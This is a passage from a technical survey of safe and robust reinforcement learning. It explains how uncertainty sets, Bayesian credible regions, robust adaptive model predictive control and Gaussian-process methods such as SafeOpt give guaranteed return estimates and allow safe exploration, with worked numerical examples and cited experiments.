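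A KL ball limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, between a model $p$ and the observed frequencies $\bar p$. The divergence is not symmetric, and its direction matters for safety. The version $\sum p\log(p/\bar p)$ is infinite whenever $p$ gives positive probability to an outcome the agent has never observed, so after ten tries without a crash, a crash is impossible in every model in the ball. The reverse version, $\sum\bar p\log(\bar p/p)$, measures how much less likely the data are under $p$ than under $\bar p$. It allows for unseen outcomes, provided the agent knows the list of possible outcomes. If the set keeps every model under which the data are at least 5% as likely as under $\bar p$, ten tries without a crash leave crash probabilities of up to 26% in the set. Petrik and Russell object that sets based on likelihood lack guarantees for finite samples, since the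 usual radius comes from a large-sample approximation.

In their experiments, they made the Hoeffding sets less conservative by treating any transition missing from the data as impossible. This is risky when rare outcomes cause most of the harm, because a crash with a 1% probability on each try has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 tries.

A Wasserstein ball limits how much probability nature can move, weighted by the distance it moves. Suppose the three states stand for 0, 1 and 2 units of stock. A radius of 0.2 lets nature move 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst, or 0.2 from the best to the middle one. Either shift lowers the value from 6 to 5. The ball excludes models that put much probability far from anything observed, but it can include models that put some on unseen states close to observed ones. This approach needs a measure of distance under which nearby states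 have similar consequences, as does Plaut and colleagues' algorithm for asking a mentor. It can also need a lot of data. If ten continuous numbers describe a state, halving the distance between the observed and true distributions can take about a thousand times as many observations.

### When the agent collects its own data

The formula for the radius assumes that $n$ is fixed in advance. But a learning agent chooses its next action based on what it has seen. If it abandons an action after a run of bad luck, it never collects the observations that would have corrected its estimate, so $n$ depends on the outcomes. The agent may also consult its uncertainty set before every action, which creates many chances for the set to exclude the true model. If the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that, in an endless run, the set will exclude the true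 model at some point with probability 1.

The agent therefore needs a sequence of sets that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all contain the true model. A simple way to get one is to allow the set after $n$ observations a failure probability of $\delta/(n(n+1))$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$ over all $n$, so the union bound applies again. In the running example, this increases the radius after 1,000 observations from 0.10 to 0.20 and lowers the guaranteed value from 5.48 to 5.02. After ten observations, the guaranteed value is 0.

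More refined methods pay less for this protection. Sinha, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation*, study a controller that estimates an unknown part of the dynamics by Bayesian linear regression. They point out that an ordinary confidence set for the weights at time $t$ cannot certify safety for all time, and they use a bound from earlier work instead. If $\tilde w$ is the error in the estimated weights and $\sigma$ the scale of the noise, then with high probability

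$$\sqrt{\tilde w^{\top}\Lambda_t\tilde w}\le\sigma\beta_t\quad\text{for all } t,$$

where the matrix $\Lambda_t$ measures the information collected so far. The leading term of $\beta_t$ is

$$\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(\Lambda_t)^{1/2}}{\delta\,\det(\Lambda_0)^{1/2}}}.$$

The information can grow in proportion to $t$, while this term grows only like $\sqrt{\log t}$, so the set still shrinks if the data are informative. Otherwise, the set can grow from one step to the next. The controller requires sets that never grow, so it ignores new data until the set is smaller.

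The designer also has to decide how long the guarantee should last. A controller that repeats a task could get tighter sets by restarting its estimate before each attempt with all the data so far. But as Sinha and colleagues note, the probability $1-\delta$ would then apply to each attempt separately. If $\delta=0.05$ and failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts would be 64%.

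### Discarding what the data contradict

An agent that knows a hard limit on the noise can avoid these corrections. In set-membership estimation, it starts with a set of possible parameters and discards any that the data contradict.

Suppose the next state is $\theta x+w$, where $x$ is the current state, $\theta$ is an unknown constant between 0.5 and 1.5, and the noise $w$ is at most 0.1 in magnitude. If the agent moves from $x=1$ to 1.05, $\theta$ must lie between 0.95 and 1.15, which rules out 80% of the original interval. If the next state after that is 1.20, then $1.05\,\theta$ lies between 1.10 and 1.30, so $\theta$ lies between about 1.048 and 1.238. Only values between about 1.048 and 1.15 fit both observations.

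Köhler, Andina and colleagues (2019), in *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control*, state the method for linear systems with several states and parameters. The matrices $A_\theta$ and $B_\theta$ describe how the state $x$ and the control input $u$ affect the next state, and $\mathbb{D}$ is the set of possible disturbances. If the system has just moved from $x$ to $x'$, the parameters compatible with this observation are

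$$\Delta=\left\{\theta:\;x'=A_\theta x+B_\theta u+d\ \text{ for some } d\in\mathbb{D}\right\},$$

and the new parameter set is the part of the old one that lies in $\Delta$. If the starting set contains the true parameter and the disturbances stay within $\mathbb{D}$, no observation can contradict the true parameter. It therefore stays in the set with certainty, at every time and however the agent chooses its actions. If the noise can exceed its supposed bound, the agent may discard the true parameter.

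How much an observation narrows the uncertainty set depends on the state in which the agent makes it. In the example, an observation at $x$ confines $\theta$ to an interval of width $0.2/|x|$. This width is 0.2 at $x=1$, but it is 2 at $x=0.1$, where the observation may not shrink the set at all. A controller that keeps the system close to zero, where it is often safest, may therefore learn very little about $\theta$.

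The noise bound also has to be tight. Suppose the agent makes 100 observations at $x=1$, with noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. Set membership then leaves an interval for $\theta$ that is 0.004 wide on average, because some noise values fall close to each extreme. A 90% confidence interval from Hoeffding's inequality would be 0.049 wide. But if the noise never exceeds 0.05 and the agent still assumes a bound of 0.1, the set-membership interval can never be narrower than 0.1, however many observations the agent makes at $x=1$. Sinha and colleagues compared set membership with Bayesian regression on a problem with two unknown weights and noise that filled its assumed range. After 25 observations, set membership had produced a much smaller set.

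With many parameters, the exact set can become too complicated to compute with, because every observation may add new faces to it. Köhler and colleagues enclose it in a hypercube and use only a fixed number of recent observations. The hypercube still contains the true parameter, but it includes some values that the data have excluded. The same method can handle slowly drifting parameters if the agent widens the interval from each old observation to allow for the drift since then.

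### Planning with a shrinking set

Robust adaptive model predictive control uses these parameter sets to plan. In ordinary model predictive control, the controller plans a short sequence of inputs, applies the first, measures the new state and plans again. A robust controller surrounds the planned path with a tube that contains every path the system could take under any parameter in the set and any permitted disturbance. The whole tube must satisfy the constraints. An adaptive controller also updates the parameter set, which makes the tube narrower.

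In the example, suppose the state must never exceed 1.3. Before any observation, if the controller does nothing at $x=1$, the next state could be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.6, so the controller has to brake. Once it has narrowed $\theta$ to between 0.95 and 1.15, the next state will lie between 0.85 and 1.25 without any action, so the controller can leave the system alone. Half the width of this smaller range comes from noise, and learning more about $\theta$ would not remove that half.

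Changing the model during operation could leave the controller without a safe plan. Köhler and colleagues prevent this by keeping each new parameter set inside the previous one. The tube around the rest of the old plan then lies inside the old tube, and a condition on where plans may end lets the controller extend the plan by one step. They prove that if a safe plan exists at the start, then one exists at every later step and the system never violates its constraints.

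*Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* (Sasfi, Zeilinger and Köhler, 2022) extends the approach to nonlinear systems and tests it on a simulated drone flying between obstacles in wind. The drone's mass was known to within about 1%. With the initial parameter set, the controller could not find a safe path through the smaller gap between the obstacles, so it planned to fly through a larger one. After 0.15 seconds, a single measurement had cut the parameter set by 42%, and the adaptive controller could plan a path through the smaller gap. Adaptation added only about 10% to the computing time. However, the example depends on a small initial set because, according to the paper, the method would have no feasible plan in such a cluttered space if the uncertainty were much greater.

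A smaller parameter set helps only if the planner makes good use of it. Sinha and colleagues simulated a system with an unknown force that ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the system's speed. The usual approach treats such a force as a disturbance that could take any value in its range at any time. Learning the force precisely brings almost no benefit, because the range stays the same. Their controller uses its motors to cancel the estimated force and guards only against the error in the estimate. From the same starting point, it could handle unknown forces more than twice as large as the usual approach could.

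Petrenz, Köhler and Borrelli (2025), in *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems*, found further improvement when a controller repeats the same task. In their simulation, the controller brought a mass on a spring with uncertain stiffness and damping to rest 20 times from the same starting point. It reuses earlier planned paths to learn where a plan can safely end and the remaining cost from there. In the last attempt its cost was 140, compared with 159 for the 2019 method of Köhler and colleagues and 135 for a controller that knew the true parameters. It also planned only 12 steps ahead instead of 25, which cut the average computing time from 11.9 to 3.6 seconds. Both methods narrow the parameter set with the same algorithm, so most of the improvement probably comes from better planning. When the new controller planned only 6 steps ahead, its cost rose to 161, slightly above the 2019 method's.

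## How does prior knowledge narrow it further?

In the three-state example, the Hoeffding ball guarantees a value of only 0.88 after ten observations, partly because it includes models whose transition probabilities would seem implausible to anyone who knew the application. Prior knowledge can exclude these models or give them less weight. It can be numerical, such as results from similar systems, or structural, such as a list of impossible transitions.

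### From a prior to a credible region

The usual prior for a single state and action is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter, or pseudo-count, for each possible next state. To update it, the agent adds the number of times it has observed each next state to that state's pseudo-count. The expected probability of a next state is then its share of the total count. A prior with pseudo-counts of 30, 20 and 50 therefore carries the same weight as 100 earlier observations.

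Petrik and Russell give their three-state example pseudo-counts of 1, 1 and 1, a uniform prior that favours no distribution over any other. After ten tries that reach the three states 3, 2 and 5 times, the posterior has parameters 4, 3 and 6, and the expected value of the action is 5.8.

To get a guarantee from this posterior, they build a credible region that they call BCI. It is an L1 ball around the posterior mean $\bar p_{s,a}$, with the smallest radius that leaves out less than the permitted share of the posterior probability:

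$$\psi_{s,a}=\min\left\{\psi:\ \Pr\nolimits_{P^\star}\left[\|p^\star_{s,a}-\bar p_{s,a}\|_1>\psi\mid D\right]<\frac{\delta}{SA}\right\}.$$

This radius has no general formula, so the algorithm estimates it by sampling. It draws many models from the posterior and averages them to get the nominal model. It then sorts the sampled models by their distance from the nominal model and picks the radius that leaves out the required share of them. This works with any prior that allows sampling from the posterior.

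With $\delta=0.1$, the permitted share in the example is 0.033. The radius is about 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the Hoeffding ball, and the guaranteed value rises to 2.7. With a correct prior worth 100 observations, the radius falls to about 0.22 and the guaranteed value rises to 4.9. Matching that guarantee with the Hoeffding ball would take about 230 observations. A wrong prior of the same weight would also shrink the ball, but would center it in the wrong place.

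### What a designer can know in advance

Pseudo-counts suit a designer who has data from similar systems, but they can influence the model more than intended. Even a uniform prior, which seems to express ignorance, has pseudo-counts that add up to 300 when there are 300 possible next states. After ten real observations, the nominal model therefore still depends almost entirely on the assumption that all next states are equally likely.

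The designer often knows that most transitions are impossible. For example, a robot can't cross a room in one step. This knowledge reduces the exponential term in the Hoeffding radius. If the agent knows which three of 300 states can follow each state, reaching a radius of 0.33 takes about 180 observations of each state instead of 3,900. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) uses such knowledge in statistical model checking, which estimates from simulations how likely a system is to reach a given set of states. Where only one next state is possible, the agent has nothing to estimate, so it can use its whole allowance for failure on the other transitions. Together, such knowledge and better confidence intervals cut the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100.

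A parametric law goes further by replacing many unknown probabilities with a few unknown constants. In Petrik and Russell's inventory problem, a shop starts the day with five units and orders none. Demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the agent has to learn only the mean, for which the prior is centred on 3. The law excludes any model in which the shop often ends the day with one unit or with five but rarely with three. Their second example is a pest population that multiplies by a growth rate each period, up to its habitat's capacity. Treatment lowers the growth rate by an amount that depends on a few uncertain coefficients. Gaussian processes can be used in a similar way when the form of the law is unknown.

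The same constants may govern many states, so data from one state can narrow the uncertainty in another. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, illustrate this with a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable channels. The probability that a command arrives is $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2$, where the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ depend on the rover's position and are known. The reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are unknown but the same everywhere. A confidence interval $[l,u]$ for one position gives the constraint

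$$l\le v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2\le u,$$

which confines the pair $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ to a strip. The uncertainty set is the region where the strips from all positions overlap.

Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 at one position, where the data show that the probability is between 0.65 and 0.75. At a second position, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability is between 0.75 and 0.85. At a third position, with weights 0.1 and 0.9, the probability equals twice the first minus the second, so it must lie between 0.45 and 0.75, even though the rover has never been there. An older technique, parameter tying, pools data from transitions that have exactly the same formula, but it would give no information about the third position.

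This approach needs no prior distribution. Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the region contains the true parameters with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever their values, provided that the formulas are correct. A set with shared parameters is not rectangular, which makes it hard to compute with, so they enclose it in larger sets that are easier to handle. This preserves the guarantee but brings back some of the conservatism. In their tests, the uncertainty was still substantially smaller than with a separate interval for each transition.

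### Why the set need not contain the true model

A credible region protects against errors in every direction, including those that don't affect the agent's return. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three next states, two that yield 0.25 and one that yields −1. The posterior over their probabilities has parameters 10, 10 and 1. Most of the uncertainty is about how probability is divided between the first two states, which doesn't affect the return because both yield the same amount. The credible ball must still be wide enough to cover this uncertainty, and in the worst case that full width goes toward making the third state more likely. This lowers the return guaranteed at 80% confidence to 0.025, even though the return exceeds about 0.15 with 80% posterior probability (the paper gives 0.17).

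A safe return estimate requires much less than coverage. Let $\hat v$ be the values that the agent has computed for its policy $\pi$. It is enough that, in each state $s$ with $a=\pi(s)$,

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\hat v(s')\ \le\ \sum_{s'}p^\star_{s,a}(s')\,\hat v(s').$$

Each one-step calculation must not be too optimistic about the values actually in use. This is enough to ensure that $\hat v$ never exceeds the true value. Suppose it did, and let $e$ be its largest excess. In the state with that excess, the immediate reward is the same in both calculations, so the error must come from the next states. There $\hat v$ is too high by at most $e$, which discounting reduces to $\gamma e$. So $e\le\gamma e$, which is impossible if $e$ is positive.

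In the Bayesian reading, the agent can check this condition for given values $v$ with a single number, $g(v)$. This is the largest number that the true expected next value equals or exceeds with posterior probability at least $1-\delta/(SA)$. An uncertainty set is safe for $v$ exactly when it contains a model whose expected next value is $g(v)$ or less. In the running example, $g(v)$ is about 3.6 with the uniform prior and 5.2 with the correct prior worth 100 observations.

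| Guaranteed value after ten observations (true value 6) | Uniform prior | Correct prior worth 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding ball (uses no prior) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Credible ball (BCI) | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Posterior quantile $g$ | 3.6 | 5.2 |

Only the 5.2 in the last column is high enough for the agent to choose this action, correctly, over the alternative worth exactly 5.

A set with only one model can give a guarantee as good as the quantile's. For example, the set containing only the probabilities 0.54, 0.2 and 0.26 gives a value of 3.6, even though its coverage is zero because the posterior gives no probability to any single point. This argument depends on the Bayesian interpretation, because in the frequentist interpretation the computed values change with the random data and the agent can't treat them as fixed.

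### Fitting the sets to the values

Such a small set is safe only for the values it was built for. If the three states were worth 10, 5 and 0 instead, the single model above would give 6.4, but the true value would be 4. In a full MDP, the agent does not know the final values in advance, because they depend on the uncertainty sets and the best choice of sets depends on the values.

Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), deals with this circularity by trial and error:

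1. Start a list of candidate value functions with a first guess, such as the values under the posterior mean model.
2. For each state and action, compute $g(v)$ for every $v$ on the list. Then find the smallest L1 ball that includes, for each $v$, a model with an expected next value of $g(v)$ or less. The centre of the ball can be anywhere.
3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls, which gives a new policy and new values.
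4. Check whether the balls are safe for the new values as well. If they are, stop and report the policy with its return. If not, add the new values to the list and go back to step 2.

In the running example, a list with only the original values gives a ball of radius zero. Adding the reversed values increases the radius to about 0.42, still below the credible ball's 0.62. When the algorithm stops, its estimate is safe with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. The algorithm may never stop, so Petrik and Russell suggest using the BCI sets wherever the check still fails after a fixed number of rounds.

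They tested the methods on simulated data from known models. The simplest test had five possible next states, worth 1 to 5, and a uniform Dirichlet prior. The Hoeffding and BCI estimates never failed, and BCI's were tighter. RSVF's were tighter still and were too high about 5% of the time, the rate that the 95% guarantee allows. Solving the posterior mean model gave the tightest estimates, but they were too high far too often to serve as a guarantee. The single-update test favors RSVF because RSVF received the correct values at the start and needed only one round. The true model also came from the same prior that the methods used.

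Two tests used full MDPs. In RiverSwim, a small benchmark in which an agent swims against a current, BCI with a uniform prior did only slightly better than the Hoeffding sets, while RSVF did considerably better. In the pest population problem, with 20 states, two actions and an informative prior, BCI clearly improved on the Hoeffding sets and RSVF improved on BCI. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), an earlier version of the work, reports that RSVF's improvement over BCI was almost a factor of two.

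On both full problems, however, none of the robust methods ever gave too high an estimate. They were meant to allow failures 5% of the time in RiverSwim and 10% in the population problem, so even RSVF was too conservative. Russel and Petrik blame the union bound over states, the approximate construction of the sets and rectangularity. Sampling is another difficulty. With 40 state-action pairs and $\delta=0.1$, the permitted failure level for each pair is 0.0025, so with 1,000 posterior samples the result depends on the two or three most extreme ones.

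A conference reviewer of Petrik and Russell's paper asked why anyone with an accurate prior would bother with robustness. Such an agent could choose the policy with the best average return over the posterior. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) takes this approach, using a group of learned models in place of the posterior. The average is never lower than the worst case over all models that the posterior allows. In the running example with the uniform prior, the average is 5.8 and the worst case is 0. An agent that uses the average picks the uncertain action over the one worth exactly 5, and this happens to be right. But under the same posterior, there is a one in four chance that the uncertain action is worth less than 5. The average is the right criterion for someone who can accept that risk, but it is not a safe return estimate.

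### Using the quantile directly

Lobo and colleagues avoid building sets at all. Their update replaces the worst case over a set with a low quantile of the posterior, known in finance as the value at risk:

$$v(s)\leftarrow\max_a\ \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\left[\sum_{s'}\tilde p_{s,a}(s')\big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big)\right].$$

Here $\tilde p$ is a random draw from the posterior, and the reward may depend on the next state. For each action, the algorithm computes the result under every sampled model and takes the value that a share $1-\alpha$ of the results reach or exceed. Repeated updates converge, as they do with the ordinary Bellman equation. This method gives the same one-step guarantee as RSVF without its list of candidates or its risk of never stopping.

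Prior knowledge also reduces the number of terms in the union bound. Once the data are fixed, the policy that the algorithm returns is fixed too, and it uses one action in each state. Lobo and colleagues can therefore set $\alpha=\delta/S$ instead of $\delta/(SA)$. For an inventory problem with 30 states and 30 actions, this shrinks the safety margin by about a quarter if the posterior is roughly normal.

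They also compare the sizes of the sets. As data accumulate and the posterior becomes normal, the quantile update is equivalent to guarding against an ellipsoid whose radius, measured in standard deviations, does not depend on the number of states. Any credible region with the same failure level must extend further in at least one direction, by a factor of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}}}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)},$$

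where the numerator comes from the chi-squared distribution with $S-1$ degrees of freedom and the denominator from the normal distribution. This factor grows like $\sqrt S$. At $\alpha=0.05$ it is about 1.5 for three possible next states, 5 for 50 and 11 for 300. The extra size costs the agent something only if it lies in a direction that affects the values. The theorem also assumes so much data that the prior no longer matters, so it says nothing about how much a good prior helps when data are scarce.

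Lobo and colleagues scored each policy by the return it reached or exceeded on 95% of held-out posterior models. On the inventory problem, the quantile method scored 458, a credible ball with optimised weights 454, and an unweighted ball 370. On a pest problem with 50 states, the quantile method scored −4,577, the optimised ball −5,408, and the unweighted ball −6,013. The three methods showed no clear difference on RiverSwim. A fourth method, which puts more weight on average performance, scored slightly higher on inventory (461) but much lower on the pest problem (−6,933).

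The quantile update still treats every state and action separately. Lobo and colleagues call this its main limitation, and they do not expect to find a tractable version that accounts for correlations.

### Sets that are not rectangular

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares a rectangular set to a cube in which the worst-case model lies near a corner, where every error is close to its maximum. In a cube with 100 dimensions, a corner is ten times as far from the centre as the middle of a face. If the errors in different states are independent, they are very unlikely to all be extreme and harmful at once. A sphere excludes the corners by limiting the total error. The paper shows that a sphere is a union of infinitely many rectangular sets, each dividing the total error differently among the states and actions. This reduces the evaluation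 of a policy to easier, rectangular problems.

Sometimes the errors are linked. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives shared physical parameters and correlated estimation errors as examples. A sphere does not represent such links, so the designer needs a set like the rover's.

A similar problem arises when neural networks estimate the values of actions directly. Some methods train a group of networks and use the lowest estimate for each action. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this amounts to guarding against a box. Suppose one network values two actions at 4 and 6, and another values them at 6 and 4. A policy that picks each action half the time is worth 5 according to both networks, but in the box both actions can be worth 4. A convex hull, which contains only mixtures of the networks' estimates, gives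 the correct 5. Chenreddy and Delage also fit an ellipsoid that covers 90% of the estimates. They tested the three shapes on fixed datasets of various sizes, with scores scaled so that 100 matches a reference policy. The largest differences were on the smallest datasets:

| Task, smallest dataset | Box | Convex hull | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 84 | 86 | 90 |
| RiverSwim | 47 | 58 | 60 |
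| CartPole | 76 | 74 | 79 |
| LunarLander | 69 | 74 | 97 |

With a hundred times as much data, the three shapes were within six points of each other on every task. Another version replaces the group with a single network that has a fixed, untrained component, which acts as a prior by keeping the estimates spread out where data are sparse. This version performed about as well as the group and needed much less computation. None of these sets has proven coverage, and Chenreddy and Delage leave finite-sample guarantees to future work.

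### Updating the set while acting

The Bayesian methods above work from a fixed dataset. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, update the posterior after each episode of experience and recentre an L1 ball on its mean. They keep the radius fixed, because optimising it every time the centre moves would be too expensive. The agent also tracks how uncertain it is about the robust value of each action, using what they call the uncertainty robust Bellman equation:

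$$w_h(s,a)=\nu_h(s,a)+\gamma^2\sum_{s',a'}\pi_h(a'\mid s')\,\mathbb E\left[\hat p_h(s'\mid s,a)\right]w_{h+1}(s',a').$$

The solution $w$ is an upper bound on the posterior variance of the robust value at step $h$ of an episode. The term $\nu$ is the uncertainty about the current step, which is approximated by a constant divided by the number of times the agent has tried the action. The sum adds the uncertainty about later steps, using the worst-case probabilities $\hat p$ from the current ball. The agent then adds a random multiple of $\sqrt w$ to each action's robust value and picks the action with the highest total. If two actions have robust values of 4.0 and 3.8, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, the agent tries the second about 35% of the time.

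For larger problems, Derman and colleagues use neural networks and a fixed uncertainty set instead of the updated ball, so only the exploration bonus changes with experience. They acknowledge that this version violates several assumptions of their theory. They trained it on a simulated Mars rover that had a 0.5% chance of failure whenever it moved towards its goal. The uncertainty set contained 15 failure probabilities drawn from the whole range between 0 and 1. An ordinary robust agent with this set avoided moving towards the goal, so it never reached it, even at the true failure rate. The agent with the bonus reached the goal, and its performance fell less at higher failure rates than that of a non-robust agent with a similar bonus.

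A better set might have helped the robust agent just as much, since most of the 15 probabilities were far above the true one. The bonus also makes the agent try actions it knows little about, and the method doesn't limit the probability of entering a trap. In Heaven or Hell, a prior that treats the two actions alike would give both the same bonus, and the agent would end up in Hell half the time.

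## How do learned models of the dynamics make exploration safe?

An agent with a reliable bound on its model's error can explore more safely than one that uses only an exploration bonus. It can consider only actions that are safe under every model of the dynamics within that bound, and choose the most informative of them. Each result reduces the uncertainty and makes more actions available. Most of this work uses Gaussian processes, which suit the continuous states and actions of robots.

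### Gaussian-process regression

Suppose an engineer is tuning a controller with one adjustable setting. Let $x$ be the change from the current setting and $f(x)$ the resulting performance score, which must never fall below 0. The engineer can learn $f(x)$ only by running the machine with that change.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Its mean function is the best guess before any data, here zero everywhere. Its kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two points. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

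$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where the length scale $\ell$ determines how far the information from a measurement reaches. With $\ell=1$, the correlation between two scores is 0.88 at a distance of 0.5, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2.

Conditioning on $t$ measurements $y$ with noise variance $\lambda$ gives a new Gaussian process, with mean and variance

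$$\mu_t(x)=k_t(x)^{\top}(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma_t^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_t(x)^{\top}(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}k_t(x).$$

Here $k_t(x)$ is the vector of covariances between $x$ and the measured points, and $K_t$ is the matrix of covariances among the measured points. The posterior mean $\mu_t$ is the nominal model. The posterior standard deviation $\sigma_t$ depends on where the engineer has measured but not on the results, so the engineer can calculate in advance how much a measurement would reduce it.

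If a single noise-free measurement at the present setting gives a score of 1.5, the formulas reduce to $\mu(x)=1.5\,k(x,0)$ and $\sigma(x)=\sqrt{1-k(x,0)^2}$:

| Change in setting $x$ | Posterior mean $\mu$ | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | $\mu-2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.99 | −1.78 |

### How wrong the model can be

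Safe exploration needs a band around $\mu_t$ that contains the whole function, at every point and after every measurement. The usual result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le\beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } t.$$

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove this with

$$\beta_t=B+R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_t+1+\ln(1/\delta)\right)},$$

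provided that $\lambda$ is at least 1. $R$ is the scale of the noise, and $B$ is an upper bound on a quantity called the RKHS norm of $f$.

Every kernel has its own reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. It contains all weighted sums of kernel functions, $f(x)=\sum_i c_i\,k(x,x_i)$, and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is

$$\|f\|_k^2=\sum_{i,j}c_i c_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

The norm is large if the function takes large values or is irregular. The link with irregularity comes from the inequality

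$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\|f\|_k\sqrt{k(x,x)+k(x',x')-2k(x,x')}.$$

A value of $B$ can only be interpreted alongside the kernel. With $\ell=1$, a function that changes by 1 over a distance of 1 must have a norm of at least 1.13, and one that changes by 1 over a distance of 0.1 must have a norm of at least 10. With $\ell=0.1$, the minimum for the steeper change falls to 1.13.

Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, explain why $B$ multiplies $\sigma$. With noise-free data, $\sigma(x)$ is exactly the largest error the posterior mean can make at $x$ if the true function has a norm of 1. If the norm is at most $B$, the error is at most $B\sigma(x)$. The other term in $\beta_t$ allows for noise. It contains the maximum information gain $\gamma_t$, the most that any $t$ measurements could reveal about the function. For a squared exponential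 kernel in $d$ dimensions, $\gamma_t$ grows no faster than $(\ln t)^{d+1}$.

The guarantee is frequentist, even though a Gaussian process looks like a Bayesian prior. Chowdhury and Gopalan describe the prior as "only an aid to algorithm design". For kernels like this one, a function drawn from the prior lies outside the RKHS with probability 1, so no finite $B$ bounds its norm. The designer therefore has to get the norm bound from prior knowledge other than the Gaussian process.

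### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, introduced by Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, uses such a band to find the best setting without ever trying one that scores below a threshold $h$. It starts from a seed set of settings known to be safe, and then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the band and intersect it with all earlier bands, which gives a lower bound $l(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x)$ on the score at each setting.
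2. Certify new settings as safe. The original rule certifies $x'$ if some setting $x$ that is already certified satisfies $l(x)-L\,|x-x'|\ge h$, where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant. A simpler rule, common in later versions, certifies $x'$ if $l(x')\ge h$.
3. Among the certified settings, find those that might be the best and those that might allow further settings to be certified if they scored well.
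4. Measure the setting with the widest interval in these two groups.

In the example, the threshold is 0. Suppose the engineer knows that the norm is at most 2 and that measurements are noise-free, so $\beta=2$. The last column of the table is then the lower bound. It is non-negative wherever $k(x,0)\ge 0.8$, which means for changes of up to 0.67 in either direction. (The original rule, with $L=2$, would certify changes of up to 0.75.)

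Within the certified range, the score is most uncertain at the two ends, where it could be anywhere between 0 and 2.4. Suppose SafeOpt measures the right-hand end and gets a score of 1.5. The lower bound is then non-negative from −0.70 to 1.37, so this one safe measurement extends the certified range by more than half. If the score had been 0.5, the right-hand end would have moved only to 0.86.

Noise slows this down. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) recommends a $\beta$ that replaces $\gamma_t$ with the information in the data actually collected. With a noise level of 0.1 and $\delta=0.1$, this $\beta$ is about 5 after the first measurement, so SafeOpt could certify changes of only 0.27 instead of 0.67. Repeating the measurement at the same setting would not help, because $\beta$ also multiplies the uncertainty due to distance, which repetition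 cannot reduce. The original paper's $\beta$ was far larger. For a norm of 2, a noise level of 1, $\gamma_t=5$, $\delta=0.1$ and 100 measurements, it is about 700, while Chowdhury and Gopalan's is about 6.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt never measures an unsafe setting and eventually finds a setting whose performance is within $\varepsilon$ of the best it can safely reach. If a better setting lies beyond a stretch of unsafe ones, SafeOpt will not find it.

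The researchers tested SafeOpt on random functions drawn from a Gaussian process, on film ratings, and on data from electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats. In all three tests, SafeOpt very rarely chose anything below the threshold, whereas a standard algorithm without the safety rule soon did. The choice of kernel made the tests favourable to SafeOpt. In the first test, the kernel was correct by construction, and for the spinal stimulation data the researchers fitted it to 351 recorded stimulations, which a clinician with a new patient would not have. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), SafeOpt's safety depends on the norm bound, the kernel and the kernel's parameters, all of which can be wrong.

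### Expanding a region of attraction

SafeOpt treats each trial as a single choice with a single score. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used it to tune the controller of a flying robot. SafeOpt needs no model of how the robot moves, but the result applies to only one task, and the robot has to return to its starting state after every trial.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, extended the idea to learning the dynamics themselves, and much later work builds on theirs. They write the next state as

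$$x_{t+1}=h(x_t,u_t)+g(x_t,u_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the control input, $h$ is a known model, for example from physics, and $g$ is its unknown error. A Gaussian process learns $g$, whose RKHS norm must have a known bound. The agent also needs an initial policy that is safe in some small region.

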